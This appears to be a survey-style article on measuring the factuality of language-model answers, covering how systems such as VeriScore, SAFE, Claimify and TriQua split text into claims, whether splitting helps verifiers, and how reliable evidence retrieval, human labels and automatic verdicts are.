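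Three people each compared VeriScore's and SAFE's lists of claims for 120 texts. They rarely preferred SAFE's list, and usually only slightly. They complained that SAFE extracted trivial statements ("3.2 is a number"), personal experience ("My grandpa assembled a TV") and overlapping claims. For example, SAFE listed as separate claims that Longwood House is a place, a Napoleonic museum, one of the best such museums, and one of the best in the world. The study supports VeriScore's choice of what to extract, but it does not show that an event or state is the right unit. Song and colleagues call their definition of a claim a working one, and say they cannot tell whether the Norris sentence describes one state or an event and two states.

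#### Molecular Facts: the least context that identifies the subject

Gunjal and Durrett propose "molecular" claims, which satisfy two conditions. *Decontextuality* requires a claim to mean the same on its own as it did in the text. *Minimality* requires it to be the version that the most documents would fully support, among those that meet the first condition. "Ann Jansson, the Swedish footballer" is therefore better than a description that includes her date of birth and a former club. Many pages about her omit those details, so a strict verifier checking against one of them would reject a correct claim.

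To produce these claims, GPT-4 first identifies the subject and judges from memory whether several people or things share that name. If so, it picks a type of detail that would tell them apart, such as profession or year of birth. It then rewrites the claim using the original answer. Metropolitansky and Larson object that this relies on the model's memory, which may be wrong, and requires the model to resolve ambiguities that the text leaves open.

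Gunjal and Durrett tested how often added context could hide the location of an error. They used 812 claims from ChatGPT's answers and two simpler ways of adding context: SAFE's instructions and a basic prompt. For instance, "The album was released in 2018" might become a claim that the compilation album *Blackpink in Your Area* came out that year. A language model then wrote evidence that confirmed the date but did not mention that the album was a compilation. After checking the affected cases by hand, they concluded that unnecessary context could cause a wrong verdict for 1.7% of claims with SAFE's instructions and 9.6% with the basic prompt. In a biography with 40 claims, that would be about one claim and four claims. Because the researchers designed the evidence to cause wrong verdicts, these figures show how many claims are vulnerable, not how often errors occur in practice.

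A second test used 726 claims about people who share a name with someone else. The verifier's answer counted as correct only if it matched the human annotators' verdict and, for supported claims, relied on a page about the right person.

| Type of claim | Average length | Correct verdicts | Correct verdicts on unsupported claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| No added context | 7.6 words | 68.7% | 22.4% |
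| SAFE's instructions | 9.9 words | 73.4% | 31.9% |
| Molecular | 15.0 words | 74.7% | 38.8% |
| Basic prompt | 15.6 words | 76.2% | 33.6% |

All three ways of adding context helped, but the basic prompt was slightly more accurate overall than the molecular method. The evidence for molecular claims comes more from a very small sample of 25 examples, in which people judged that 52% of the molecular claims had the right amount of context, compared with 24% for SAFE and 16% for the basic prompt. Even with molecular claims, the verifier failed to reject more than 60% of the unsupported statements, so identifying the person is only part of the problem.

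#### DnDScore: checking a small claim alongside its context

Adding context to a claim can change what the verifier checks. "He was a director" might become "Quentin Tarantino was an influential 1930s director", which is false even though Tarantino is a director. *DNDSCORE* (Wanner, Van Durme and Dredze, 2024) therefore gives the verifier both versions. The verifier checks only the shorter claim and uses the longer one to identify what the shorter one refers to. A single prompt can produce both versions.

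Showing the verifier both the small claim and its rewritten version can protect a correct claim from a mistake in the added context. For example, a rewritten claim about the start of the Mexican wrestler Fuerza Guerrera's career included a different wrestler's real name. The verifier rejected the rewritten claim alone but accepted the small claim when given both.

The average scores for the same biographies ranged from 33.0% to 61.5%, depending on how the system split the text, added context and checked the claims. The lowest score came from small claims without context. The highest came from adding context to each sentence before splitting it, then showing the verifier that sentence alongside each small claim. This range is much wider than in the earlier experiment with different splitting methods, partly because the verifier's task also changed here.

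A higher score may not mean more accurate checking. When the verifier saw the longer version alongside the small claim, 16.5% of verdicts changed from unsupported to supported, and 0.5% changed the other way. The context may have helped the verifier find real support, but it may also have made the verifier more lenient. The evidence that the new verdicts are better consists of selected examples. One is doubtful because the verifier accepted a rewritten claim that described Prince Daniel of Sweden as Prince Carl Philip's sibling, although Daniel is his brother-in-law.

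#### Claimify: setting aside ambiguous sentences

The methods so far assume that a sentence has one meaning that can be recovered from its context. Metropolitansky and Larson's system, Claimify, also allows for sentences that remain ambiguous. It works in three stages:

1. A language model removes anything that nobody could check, such as opinions.
2. It looks for ambiguity and asks whether readers would probably agree on one meaning, given the question and the nearby sentences. If not, it sets the whole sentence aside.
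3. It splits the remaining sentences into claims and puts inferred context in square brackets, so that a reader can see what the model added.

The ambiguity may lie in what a word or phrase such as "they" or "next year" refers to, or in the grammar. For example, "the announcement of the winning project by Ryo Taniguchi" could mean that Taniguchi announced the project or created it. A system that guesses may check something the writer never meant. But Claimify discards the whole sentence even when part of it is clear, so a false date in the same sentence would go unchecked.

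The researchers compared Claimify with other methods on 396 answers from Microsoft's Copilot chatbot. The original text entailed 99% of the claims from both Claimify and VeriScore, 97% of those from SAFE and 89% of those from the splitting prompt in *DNDSCORE*. Claimify did only slightly better than the rest on the test of whether missing context affects the verdict. With Google as the search engine, 80.6% of its claims had a satisfactory result, compared with about 78% for the other three methods.

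#### TriQua: scoring the details separately

TriQua keeps the context attached to the claim but gives partial credit. Each statement has a core triple and, where necessary, one or more *qualifiers*, which are details such as a time, place, cause or exception. The verifier sees the complete statement and marks any part that the evidence does not support. The core and each qualifier count as one unit, and repeated units count only once:

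TriQuaScore = number of different supported units ÷ total number of different units

The sentence about France has three units. If only the year were wrong, it would score 2/3, while VeriScore would give it zero. Partial credit can be too generous because qualifiers limit what the core claim means. A population figure with the wrong year may be a false statement, even though two of its three parts look correct.

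Liu and colleagues compared the three systems' scores with human scores for 157 biographies written by ChatGPT. They repeated the test with five different language models running the systems.

| System | Correlation with human scores | Average error in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| TriQua | 0.892–0.908 | 7.9–8.5 |
| VeriScore | 0.878–0.891 | 8.7–9.0 |
| RefChecker | 0.855–0.905 | 8.5–10.1 |

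TriQua had the smallest average error with all five models, though its lead was often less than one point. With three of the five, RefChecker's ranking of the biographies was slightly closer to the human annotators' ranking. A more direct test of partial credit compared TriQua with a version that scored each complete statement as supported or unsupported. Partial credit reduced the average error by 1.0 to 1.8 points.

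The comparison may favor TriQua and RefChecker because the human scores came from FActScore's small claims. A system that counts small pieces of information is likely to get closer to those scores than one that counts whole events, even if both judge the text equally well. Liu and colleagues also note that biographies may suit a structured method like theirs and that checking every detail can make the method too strict.

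### Opinions, advice and vague statements

Some sentences make no claim that can be checked against evidence. Zhang and colleagues' annotators classified 2,907 sentences from the Chinese answers. About 85% stated facts, 9% gave opinions and 2% gave instructions, such as not to follow trends blindly. The rest were mostly questions or linking sentences.

VeriScore is right to leave such material out, because counting it as unsupported would penalize a model for giving advice that someone asked for. The problem is greatest with fiction, where a method that extracted everything would count the contents of a good story as errors. Song and colleagues found that VeriScore extracted about two claims per sentence from GPT-4's biographies, but only three per hundred sentences from its stories.

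Sentences that mix a checkable claim with an opinion need more care. Claimify drops "mind blowing speeds" from a remark about how fast neutron stars spin and keeps the figure of up to 600 rotations per second. Liu and colleagues likewise instruct the model to keep the product launch but drop the praise from a statement that an "innovative" company released a product. They treat a reported opinion as a fact about whoever holds it, so a checker can verify that critics called a film thrilling without judging the film.

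People don't always agree on what is checkable. In Metropolitansky and Larson's study, three annotators decided which sentences contained a checkable claim. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, their agreement was 0.44 in the first practice round and rose to 0.72 in the main study, after they had discussed their disagreements. Different systems' instructions also conflict. Metropolitansky and Larson class the statement that someone's approach "can be valuable advice" for new executives as an opinion. In Liu and colleagues' examples, the statement that a textbook "can provide a foundational understanding" of its subject is a fact to check.

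A cautious system can leave out a lot of checkable information. Metropolitansky and Larson divided sentences into pieces of information and measured how many of the checkable pieces each method's claims covered. VeriScore covered 56.1%, compared with 87.4% for SAFE and 87.6% for Claimify. VeriScore included very little uncheckable material, but Claimify included almost as little, so a system can filter out uncheckable material without omitting as much checkable information as VeriScore did. Claimify's developers designed this test and used the same language model for extraction and judging. However, when they checked 80 sentences by hand, they agreed with 97% of the judgements about coverage.

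These systems also deliberately remove some statements that matter. Claimify dropped as speculative a warning that certain organisms may not survive much longer without conservation efforts. Scientists can't confirm the outcome yet, but they can say whether current evidence justifies the warning. Claimify also dropped a statement that many archaeological discoveries this century have changed our understanding of human history, because it gave no examples. That seems reasonable when specific examples follow, as they did here, but a vague statement without them can still leave a false impression.

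Advice can be the most important part of an answer. If a chatbot tells someone to take a dangerous dose of a drug, a system that ignores advice may not check whether the dose is safe. The answer could then receive a perfect score because it correctly describes what the drug does.

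## Does splitting make checking more accurate?

A short claim should be easier to check than a long sentence, because the verifier has only one thing to look for. But each split can introduce a mistake, and each extra claim needs its own evidence and verdict. In *Decomposition Dilemmas*, Hu, Long and Wang (2024) examined cases in which a program judged a text correctly as a whole but wrongly after splitting it, and found four types of splitting error.

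Splitting can lose context. For example, one text says that France cancelled the visas of 183 Pakistanis and deported 118 because Imran Khan had criticized President Macron's comments on Islam. The split version has one claim about the visas and another about the deportations, but neither includes the reason. If France had acted for some other reason, the text would be false, but both claims would still pass.

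Splitting can also make a claim ambiguous. Splitting a sentence about Robert Koch and the cause of tuberculosis produced several claims, including "The bacterium was discovered in 1882", which could refer to any bacterium.

Over-splitting produces trivial or misleading claims. The splitter extracted "I am an AI language model" from a chatbot's answer about the Sukhoi Su-57 fighter jet. It also split the statement that North America, Europe and Asia surround the Arctic Ocean into three claims, one for each continent, although no continent surrounds the ocean by itself.

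Finally, splitting can change the meaning. One false text says that Ferdinand Marcos and José Rizal founded the World Bank and the International Monetary Fund, but the splitter wrote four claims that they did not. All four are true, so a verifier would support them and the false text would pass.

Hu and colleagues had GPT-4o label these errors in a larger sample. Its labels matched human judgements in 83 of 100 cases. FActScore's prompt over-split far more often than VeriScore's, which lost context more often.

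### Whole texts against split texts

Hu and colleagues then compared checking texts whole with checking them in pieces, using the splitting prompts from FActScore, VeriScore and WiCE. The verifiers were AlignScore and MiniCheck, two small models built to check claims against documents, and GPT-4o-mini, a general-purpose OpenAI model. The program searched for evidence on each claim and scored it between 0 and 1. It combined the scores with a harmonic mean, an average that low values pull down strongly, and counted the text as supported if the result was above 0.5.

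The table gives balanced accuracy, which is the average of the verifier's accuracy on supported texts and its accuracy on unsupported ones, so guessing scores 50%. The WiCE dataset has 382 statements from Wikipedia. The part of FELM used here has 184 ChatGPT answers to general-knowledge questions, and these answers are about twice as long as the WiCE statements.

| Dataset and verifier | Unsplit | VeriScore's prompt | WiCE's prompt | FActScore's prompt |
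|---|---|---|---|---|
| WiCE, AlignScore | 54.8% | 52.2% | 56.3% | 56.9% |
| WiCE, MiniCheck | 80.0% | 74.7% | 76.8% | 71.1% |
| FELM, AlignScore | 50.9% | 56.1% | 51.0% | 54.5% |
| FELM, MiniCheck | 56.8% | 59.0% | 58.8% | 56.3% |
| FELM, GPT-4o-mini | 65.3% | 67.3% | 64.4% | 57.9% |

On WiCE, splitting raised AlignScore's accuracy by two points at best and lowered MiniCheck's by three to nine. On FELM, the effect depended on both the verifier and the prompt. A two-point difference on FELM is about four answers, so the small gains could easily be due to chance. FActScore's prompt, which produced the most claims, gave MiniCheck its worst result on both datasets and GPT-4o-mini its worst result on FELM.

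Hu and colleagues conclude that splitting tends to help weak verifiers and harm strong ones. They cite an earlier study of FELM in which splitting answers into claims made ChatGPT more accurate as a verifier and GPT-4 less accurate.

Correcting errors in the split claims can recover much of the accuracy lost by splitting. When a language model looked for the four types of error and revised the claims, GPT-4o-mini's accuracy on FELM rose from 57.9% to 67.0% with FActScore's prompt, and from 67.3% to 68.3% with VeriScore's. Both revised scores are only slightly above the 65.3% for unsplit answers. The model could also decide that a text needed no splitting, so some of the improvement may come from splitting less.

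### Easier claims, more chances to go wrong

Hu and colleagues explain these results as a trade-off between easier claims and accumulated errors:

Accuracy on the unsplit text = A(whole) × (1 − e)

Accuracy after splitting = A(claim) × (1 − D) × (1 − E)

A(whole) is the verifier's accuracy on the whole text, and A(claim) is its accuracy on the simpler claims. e is the chance of an evidence error in a single search, and E is that chance over all the searches the claims require. D is the chance of a splitting error.

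Suppose that e and D are both 5% and E is 10%. A weak verifier that is right 60% of the time on whole texts and 80% of the time on claims would improve from 57% to 68% overall. A strong verifier that is right 85% of the time on whole texts and 90% on claims would fall from 81% to 77%. These numbers are invented, and Hu and colleagues did not measure the error rates in their formula. The formula also assumes that every such error leads to a wrong verdict, although a verifier choosing between two labels will sometimes be right by luck.

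If the explanation is correct, splitting should help more with longer texts. To test this, Hu and colleagues added the preceding Wikipedia sentences to each WiCE statement. MiniCheck's accuracy on the unsplit texts fell from 80.0% to 55.5%, and splitting raised it to between 55.6% and 56.5%. This is weak evidence, because the gains are tiny and the longer texts kept their old labels even though the added sentences might have been unsupported. They also cut the FELM answers into short claims, and splitting these into smaller ones lowered accuracy from 62.9% to between 59.8% and 61.9%.

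A more detailed test used 3,000 passages of one to nine sentences, assembled from Bing Chat's answers. GPT-4o split each passage into a set number of claims. The researchers measured F1, which runs from 0 to 1 and reflects how well the system picks out supported passages. For single sentences, F1 fell from 0.94 without splitting to 0.85 with nine claims. For six-sentence passages, it rose from 0.68 without splitting to 0.79 with two claims, then fell back to 0.68 with nine.

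Hu and colleagues suggest keeping the number of claims below the number of sentences in longer texts. The standard scoring systems split text much more finely. VeriScore, for example, extracts about 23 claims from a 14-sentence answer.

The way the program combines scores may also contribute to these results. Suppose one claim scores 0.1 and all the others score 1. With two claims, the harmonic mean is 0.18 and the text fails. With ten claims, it is 0.53 and the text passes, even though the verifier found the same error.

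### When the evidence is already there

Splitting helps less when the verifier already has the right document. In *MiniCheck*, Tang, Laban and Durrett (2024) tested this on datasets that pair each sentence with a document and a human label. They split each sentence into claims, usually two to four, and counted the sentence as supported only if all its claims were.

Splitting raised GPT-4's balanced accuracy only from 75.3% to 75.6%. Of seven smaller verifiers, four improved and three got worse, with changes between −3.3 and +1.2 points. The weakest lost the most, which doesn't fit the idea that splitting helps weak verifiers. How short claims affect a verifier may depend on its training as well as its accuracy.

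Splitting also multiplied the time and cost of checking by two to four. Running GPT-4 on the whole test cost $212 with splitting and $107 without it. Tang and colleagues advise against splitting until it clearly improves accuracy.

The verifier MiniCheck learns to check every part of a sentence without writing the parts out. It was trained on documents that GPT-4 wrote so that each piece of information in a claim depends on two separate sentences. It was also trained on versions with one of those sentences removed, which no longer fully support the claim. A model can only tell the versions apart if it checks all the pieces.

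In one of their examples, a summary says that airlines consider weather and labor problems beyond their control, but that experts disagree. In the interview it summarizes, the expert disagrees about labor but accepts that airlines can't control the weather. A verifier that only looks for a disagreement would miss the summary's mistake about the weather.

These tests leave out the search for evidence. Tang and colleagues note that a system may still need separate claims to find the right documents, even if it doesn't need them to judge whether a document supports a sentence.

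### Does each claim need its own evidence?

After splitting a text, a system can give the verifier the same evidence for every claim or select evidence for each one. In *The Alignment Bottleneck in Decomposition-Based Claim Verification*, Akhter, Ruggeri and colleagues (2026) compared these approaches using 399 complex rumours posted on Twitter during breaking news, which they split into 1,169 claims. Annotators labelled each claim true, false or unverified and marked the passages in news articles that justified the label.

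The language model Qwen3-14B then judged whether each rumour as a whole was true or false. The scores below are macro-F1, which weights performance on true and false rumours equally.

| What the model received | Macro-F1 |
|---|---|
| The whole rumour and all its evidence | 0.564 |
| Claims with the same evidence repeated | 0.581 |
| Claims with matched evidence | 0.549 |
| Claims with the same evidence repeated, plus the correct verdicts | 0.587 |
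| Claims with matched evidence, plus the correct verdicts | 0.627 |

In tests by Akhter and colleagues, the model did worse on split rumours with matched evidence alone than on unsplit rumours. They emphasize a gain of 0.0625 from matched evidence, but it appeared only when they also gave the model the annotators' verdict on every claim, which a real system would not have.

They also tried replacing the annotators' verdicts with Qwen's own. When each claim was paired with its own evidence, macro-F1 was 0.596, but the apparent gain over unsplit rumours was about as large as the variation between runs. When the same evidence was repeated for every claim, macro-F1 fell to 0.434. Wrong verdicts on the claims therefore seem to do more harm when the evidence is not sorted by claim. Even the better result relied on people to select the passages.

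On two other datasets, which had no matched evidence, the researchers gave the model the split claims without verdicts and repeated the full evidence after every claim. Macro-F1 fell from 0.755 to 0.688 on MMM-Fact, which covers many subjects, and from 0.737 to 0.725 on COVID-Fact, a difference small enough to be chance. Some of the loss may come from this repetition. Systems such as VeriScore avoid it by searching for evidence on each claim and judging each claim separately, so the drop on MMM-Fact doesn't show that they would do better without splitting.

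### A case where splitting helped

*CREDENCE* reports more favorable results. It tested a version of the language model Qwen3-8B as the verifier on five fact-checking datasets, with and without splitting.

| Dataset | Unsplit | CREDENCE's splitting | FActScore-style splitting |
|---|---|---|---|
| FEVER (Wikipedia) | 89.8% | 90.0% | 80.9% |
| PubHealth (health) | 68.8% | 69.9% | 68.6% |
| LIAR-PLUS (politics) | 51.1% | 67.0% | 58.3% |
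| SciFact (science) | 54.1% | 79.9% | 75.4% |
| CovidFact (COVID-19) | 69.1% | 71.2% | 49.4% |

CREDENCE's splitting raised accuracy on all five datasets, while FActScore-style splitting lowered it on three. This may be because CREDENCE prompts the model to keep every name and number, as well as reporting verbs such as "said". In one example, FActScore-style splitting dropped the number from a statement about 1,000 years.

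The largest gain, on SciFact, was over a very weak baseline. Checking unsplit claims scored 54.1%, while a program that always answered "refuted" would score 66%, because the test has 124 refuted claims and 64 supported ones.

The gain also depends on how the system combines the verdicts, which *CREDENCE* describes in two conflicting ways. In one description the majority decides, and in the other a single refuted claim refutes the whole text. Under the second rule, splitting a text into more claims gives the verifier more chances to refute it. This can raise accuracy on a dataset where most texts are false, even if the verifier is no better at telling true from false.

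The verdict on one false statement from SciFact depends on which rule is used. The statement splits into three claims about a gene variant called APOE4. The evidence supports two of them, which describe effects on nerve cells, and refutes the third, that the variant causes certain cells to degenerate. A majority vote would accept the statement, and only the stricter rule would reject it.

### Fitting the claims to the verifier

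The best claim size may depend on the verifier. In *Optimizing Decomposition for Optimal Claim Verification*, Lu, Ziems and colleagues (2025) merged human-checked claims from FActScore's biographies into larger ones containing two, four, eight or sixteen pieces of information. They measured each verifier's confidence as the gap between the probabilities it gave to "true" and "false". With retrieved evidence, a Llama 3 model was most confident when claims contained one piece of information, an older Llama model when they contained two, and a T5 model trained for the task when they contained four.

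Their method, *dynamic decomposition*, learns when to stop splitting. A small neural network decides whether to split each claim in two. If so, a language model writes the new claims and the verifier judges them. The network receives a reward if the verifier's confidence rises, and from this it learns which claims are worth splitting. The process ends when the network decides not to split any of the remaining claims.

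The network learns from confidence because the newly written claims have no human labels. Confidence correlated with accuracy at 0.88 across the tests, but training a system to raise confidence doesn't guarantee higher accuracy. For PerplexityAI's claims with two or four pieces of information, dynamic decomposition was on average 12 percentage points more accurate than fixed prompts. For ChatGPT's claims of the same size, confidence rose but accuracy mostly fell. With retrieved evidence and four pieces per claim, dynamic decomposition scored 65.2%, while the fixed prompts scored 80.9% to 88.7%.

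Lu and colleagues attribute this to ChatGPT's claims being harder for a weak verifier to judge. Another possible explanation is that their system splits less and therefore rejects less. It accepts a text only if every claim passes, so fewer claims mean fewer chances of rejection. Splitting less would raise accuracy where most texts are true and lower it where most are false. Several fixed prompts scored exactly 83.5% on ChatGPT's four-piece claims and 39.2% on PerplexityAI's, as they would if they rejected everything. If so, most of ChatGPT's claims in that test were false and most of PerplexityAI's were true.

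A later test supports the idea that the system splits very little. *Distill and Align Decomposition for Enhanced Claim Verification* found that the system produced an average of 1.66 claims per text, compared with 22.92 for FActScore's prompt. The paper's method, which averaged 8.14, trains a language model to write better claims and choose their size. It rewards the model when its claims lead MiniCheck to the right verdict on the whole text and when they meet a checklist of qualities, such as naming people explicitly.

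Across six tests, this method had a macro-F1 of 71.75%. It scored 5.84 points higher than dynamic decomposition, which ran with the Llama verifier it was designed for, but only 1.99 points higher than VeriScore's prompt, which needs no training. Both studies' results suggest that some ways of splitting suit a verifier better than others. Neither study compares its method with checking unsplit texts, so the results don't suggest that splitting is better than leaving the text whole.

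### Splitters that correct the text

A language model that splits a text into claims may use its own knowledge of the subject to correct an error in the text. Suppose a biography says Edmund Hillary climbed Everest in 1955, but the splitter writes "Edmund Hillary climbed Everest in 1953." The verifier finds support for 1953, and the biography gets credit for a claim it never made. More careful checking wouldn't catch the error, because the verifier receives only the corrected claim.

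In *Decomposition-Induced Context-Memory Conflict*, Yen (2026) tested how often this happens. The model Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct wrote biographies of well-known people, and Yen changed a year in 176 of them. The same model then split the altered biographies into claims, following several instructions.

When the model was told to correct any facts it knew to be wrong, 4.3% of its claims, spread across 60 of the 176 biographies, contradicted the biography and matched the model's own knowledge. With other instructions, including a FActScore-style prompt, an automatic check flagged 0.2% to 0.5% of claims, and most of these were not real corrections. On inspection, Yen found one real correction among 1,748 claims with a neutral prompt and one among 3,082 with the FActScore-style prompt.

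The percentages understate the risk to the altered facts, because most claims did not mention the changed year. Among the claims that gave either the original or the altered year, the model restored the original in 108 of 170 (64%) when told to make corrections, compared with 4 of 186 (2%) with the neutral prompt and 5 of 189 (3%) with the FActScore-style prompt. Yen did not measure how much this changes factuality scores, and the results may not be typical because they come from a small model splitting biographies of famous people.

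The low rates for prompts that don't ask for corrections are reassuring, but checking each claim against the text can't show what the list of claims leaves out. The two claims about France's treatment of Pakistani citizens would both count as faithful, even though the reason is missing.

A simple safeguard is to compare each claim with the original text before looking for outside evidence. Yen tried this with a model trained to detect contradictions, and the model gave a corrected year a higher contradiction score than a faithfully copied one 99.8% of the time. Changed years are unusually easy to detect, so this check could still miss subtler changes.

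### Judging a text and finding its errors

Splitting a single sentence usually does little to help a strong verifier that has the right document, and it may make the verifier less accurate. Splitting is more promising for long answers, because one document probably won't cover everything and a verifier may overlook part of the text. Even then, a few well-formed claims can work better than many tiny ones. The verifiers in these experiments are much weaker than the best models in late 2026. Stronger verifiers probably benefit less from simpler claims, although stronger splitters should also make fewer mistakes.

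Splitting a text can also show which part is wrong. If a verifier rejects a 40-claim biography as a whole, the reader still doesn't know whether the problem is the birthplace, the career or a prize. Tang and colleagues acknowledge that their verifier, MiniCheck, doesn't show where an error is, and suggest splitting as one solution. The largest version in their paper lost 1.4 points of accuracy when they split the sentences, but knowing which part to correct may be worth the loss in accuracy.

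Factual precision requires some form of splitting because the score is a share of claims. Most of the experiments above tested only the final verdict on the whole text, so they don't show how often the verifier flagged the right claim. A text with one false claim will get the correct verdict of "unsupported" even if the verifier accepts that claim and wrongly rejects a true one. Akhter and colleagues leave open whether separate verdicts help journalists find disputed claims or just give them more to read.

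One option is to check each sentence whole and split only those that fail. This would save money and avoid splitting errors in sentences that pass, and splitting the failed sentences would still help locate the faulty part. But any error that the verifier missed in a whole sentence would not be checked again.

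## How reliable is the verdict on each claim?

However a system splits a text into claims, its verdict on a claim can be wrong because the search missed the right page, the system picked the wrong passage, or the verifier misread a passage that settles the question.

### How the evidence can fall short

Many systems rely on the snippets in search results and never open the pages themselves. Wan, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *FaStfact*, found that these snippets averaged 24 words, while the full pages averaged about 7,000. Their system, FaStFact, downloads the pages and gives the verifier the passages that best match the claim.

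One example is the false claim that the global smartphone market grew 27% annually from 2010 to 2015. VeriScore's snippets gave growth rates only for single years and quarters, so its verdict was "not enough evidence". FaStFact found a table of annual sales, which rose from 297 million phones in 2010 to 1,424 million in 2015, and its verifier correctly refuted the claim. But the verifier's reason was that growth had varied from year to year, which doesn't rule out an average of 27%. A stronger reason is that the sales figures imply average growth of about 37% a year.

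A checking system can't open cited pages that are behind a paywall, block automated visitors or no longer load. *DEER* (2025), a benchmark for AI-written research reports, has a separate "error" label for claims that cite such pages. A system without this label may count the claims as unsupported.

Verifiers sometimes miss evidence that is worded differently from the claim. Song and colleagues describe a claim that placing extra locomotives along a long train spreads the pulling force more evenly. A search result described the same practice but called the locomotives "DPUs", and VeriScore marked the claim as unsupported. Other claims leave out information needed to check them. For example, nobody can verify "Martha had passed away" by searching unless they know which Martha it refers to.

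Evidence can also be out of date. Liu and colleagues' example gives the population of France in 2026. A page from 2015 may give a different figure, and both could be right. Even when a source fully supports a claim, the claim may be false. Huang, Ribeiro and colleagues (2026) point out in *DeepFact* that a cited paper may be outdated, disputed or cherry-picked. Checking a claim only against its own citation would miss these problems.

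### How often people agree

Song and colleagues tested how well people can do the verifier's job. They gave three annotators 320 claims from language models' answers, along with VeriScore's search results. All three labelled the same 50 claims and split the other 270. On the shared claims, all three agreed on 41, only two agreed on 7, and each chose a different label for the remaining 2.

The annotators' labels had a Fleiss kappa of 0.73, a measure of agreement among several people after allowing for chance. Any two annotators gave the same label about 87% of the time. The kappa implies that chance alone would have produced about 50% agreement, so the annotators achieved roughly 73% of the possible improvement over chance.

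Some disagreements came from simple mistakes, as when one annotator accepted a page about the writer Guillermo Sucre as evidence about Luis Guillermo Rivera. Others were harder to resolve. One claim was that parents "can" choose traits such as a child's eye color, but according to the sources they only "could" in theory. Another was that radioactive waste disposal aims to ensure public health. The evidence was a regulation that lists "protection of the general population" as an objective, and one of the three annotators did not think this was enough.

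Agreement may be higher when people only have to check a given document. For *DEER*, two people independently judged 100 claims from research reports against the documents the reports cited, and they agreed with a kappa of 0.80. The studies used different claims and slightly different versions of kappa, so the difference in agreement may not mean much.

### Unsupported does not mean false

The annotators in Song and colleagues' study gave these verdicts:

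| Verdict | Claims | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Supported | 176 | 55% |
| Contradicted | 9 | 2.8% |
| Inconclusive because the evidence was missing | 128 | 40% |
| Inconclusive because the evidence conflicted | 7 | 2.2% |

The error rate is 45% if every unsupported claim counts as false, and 2.8% if only contradicted claims do. The true rate is probably in between, but the search results aren't enough to determine where.

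Song and colleagues checked 15 of the inconclusive claims by hand, reading full pages and running further searches. They confirmed one and found weak evidence against another. Two were too vague to check, and the other 11 remained unresolved.

The share of unsupported claims that are false also depends on the kind of text. Annotators for FaStFact's benchmark separated claims that the evidence refuted from claims for which the evidence was missing or conflicting. Refuted claims made up about 43% of unsupported claims overall, about 64% in biographies, and only 16% in answers to HelloBench, a set of open-ended questions that includes requests for advice and essays. Two models with the same share of unsupported claims may therefore make very different numbers of false claims.

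A third label can keep these cases apart. Amatya and colleagues had two annotators audit automatic verdicts and let them choose "cannot tell from evidence". The annotators also had to treat a page about someone else with the same name as neither supporting nor contradicting the claim.

### Errors in the human labels

Researchers usually judge a verifier by comparing its verdicts with human labels, but those labels contain mistakes. Seo, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying the Verifiers*, collected 1,749 examples from 14 fact-checking datasets and had four language models check them. When a model disagreed with the original label, three AI judges examined its reasoning. People then reviewed the 344 examples where all three judges accepted the model's reasoning. The original label was wrong in 117 of these, the model was wrong in 68, and the other 159 were ambiguous.

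Many of the ambiguous cases depended on missing context, vague wording or background knowledge. In one, a reader had to know that "Red Devils" is a nickname for Manchester United. Others depended on how strictly to read a number, such as whether a document that gives 1000.3 supports a claim of 1000. Two annotators reviewed each of the 344 examples and at first agreed on only 52.4% of them.

Seo and colleagues corrected the wrong labels and removed the ambiguous examples to create a dataset called ClearFacts. This changed the ranking of verifiers. The small verifier MiniCheck fell from second place to fifth, while OpenAI's o1 rose from third to second. The correction process may have contributed to this, because people reviewed only the labels that conflicted with language models' verdicts, so every correction moved a label toward a model's verdict. The researchers left the four models that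 produced those verdicts out of the ranking, but similar models may still have benefited.

The wrong and ambiguous examples together made up 16% of the collection. Seo and colleagues had already filtered out many unverifiable statements and had not checked every remaining label, so they warn against applying this figure to the original datasets.

Human labels may be even less reliable for technical claims. Huang and colleagues recruited PhD-level specialists to check claims from AI-written research reports in their own fields. They hid some claims with known answers among the rest, most of them made by planting an error in a real sentence. The specialists judged only 60.8% of the hidden claims correctly. About 80% of the hidden claims were unsupported, so someone who rejected every one would have scored higher.

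The specialists did much better as referees. In later rounds, AI agents challenged existing labels with evidence, and the specialists decided whether the new argument was better than the old one. After four rounds with increasingly capable agents, the specialists' accuracy on the hidden claims reached 90.9%. Some of the improvement may have come from better agents rather than better human judgement.

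### How automatic verdicts compare

Wan and colleagues ran five systems, all using the same language model, on 400 long answers. Their score combines factual precision with a penalty for extracting too many or too few claims. Based on the human labels, the answers averaged 0.792.

| Source of the verdicts | Average score |
|---|---|
| Human annotators | 0.792 |
| FaStFact | 0.780 |
| VeriScore | 0.899 |
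| ExpertQA's method | 0.919 |
| SAFE | 0.960 |
| FacTool | 0.987 |

FaStFact came closest to the human judgments, and the other four rated the answers higher than people did. But the comparison favors FaStFact, because the annotators made their labels by reviewing and correcting its output. They may have left some of its mistakes uncorrected.

FaStFact's average also combines errors that offset each other. It gave biographies 0.677, while humans gave them 0.522, and it gave HelloBench answers 0.774, while humans gave them 0.889. Its verdicts matched the human ones for 92.9% of claims overall, but for only 87.5% in biographies. When it also had to distinguish refuted claims from those with missing or conflicting evidence, agreement on biographies fell to 68.7%.

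A verifier's most harmful mistake is often accepting an unsupported claim, because nobody may look at that claim again. *EAVer* measures how often this happens on FaStFact's benchmark. In the table, EAVer and VeriFastScore use small models trained for the task, and the other search-based systems prompt GPT-4.1. Claude Opus 4.8 works from memory. Macro-F1 again weights both labels equally.

| System | Unsupported claims accepted | Macro-F1 |
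|---|---|---|
| SAFE | 65.6% | 62.1% |
| VeriScore | 50.3% | 60.9% |
| FIRE | 48.1% | 69.3% |
| FActScore | 47.4% | 64.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 without search | 42.1% | 72.2% |
| VeriFastScore | 36.3% | 65.0% |
| EAVer | 35.9% | 74.1% |

More searching does not guarantee better verdicts. SAFE may search five times for a single claim, yet it accepted almost two thirds of the unsupported claims. FIRE, which keeps searching until it can reach a verdict, accepted nearly half. EAVer had the best results, with about three searches per answer, but still accepted more than a third.

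These rates are approximate. They cover only the claims that a system worded similarly enough to those on the human-approved list, and FActScore's claims matched that list poorly. The labels also include any mistakes in FaStFact's output that annotators missed.

Some of the remaining errors occur even when the search finds enough evidence. EAVer's developers collected 794 cases where it made this kind of error, to train it further. EAVer was 67.3% accurate when its confidence was medium, compared with 85.1% when it was high and 80.4% when it was low. The developers suggest that claims that seem familiar lead to broad searches. For example, someone checking whether Einstein won the Nobel Prize in 1922 will find pages that mention both the 1921 prize and its presentation in 1922, and may confuse the two.

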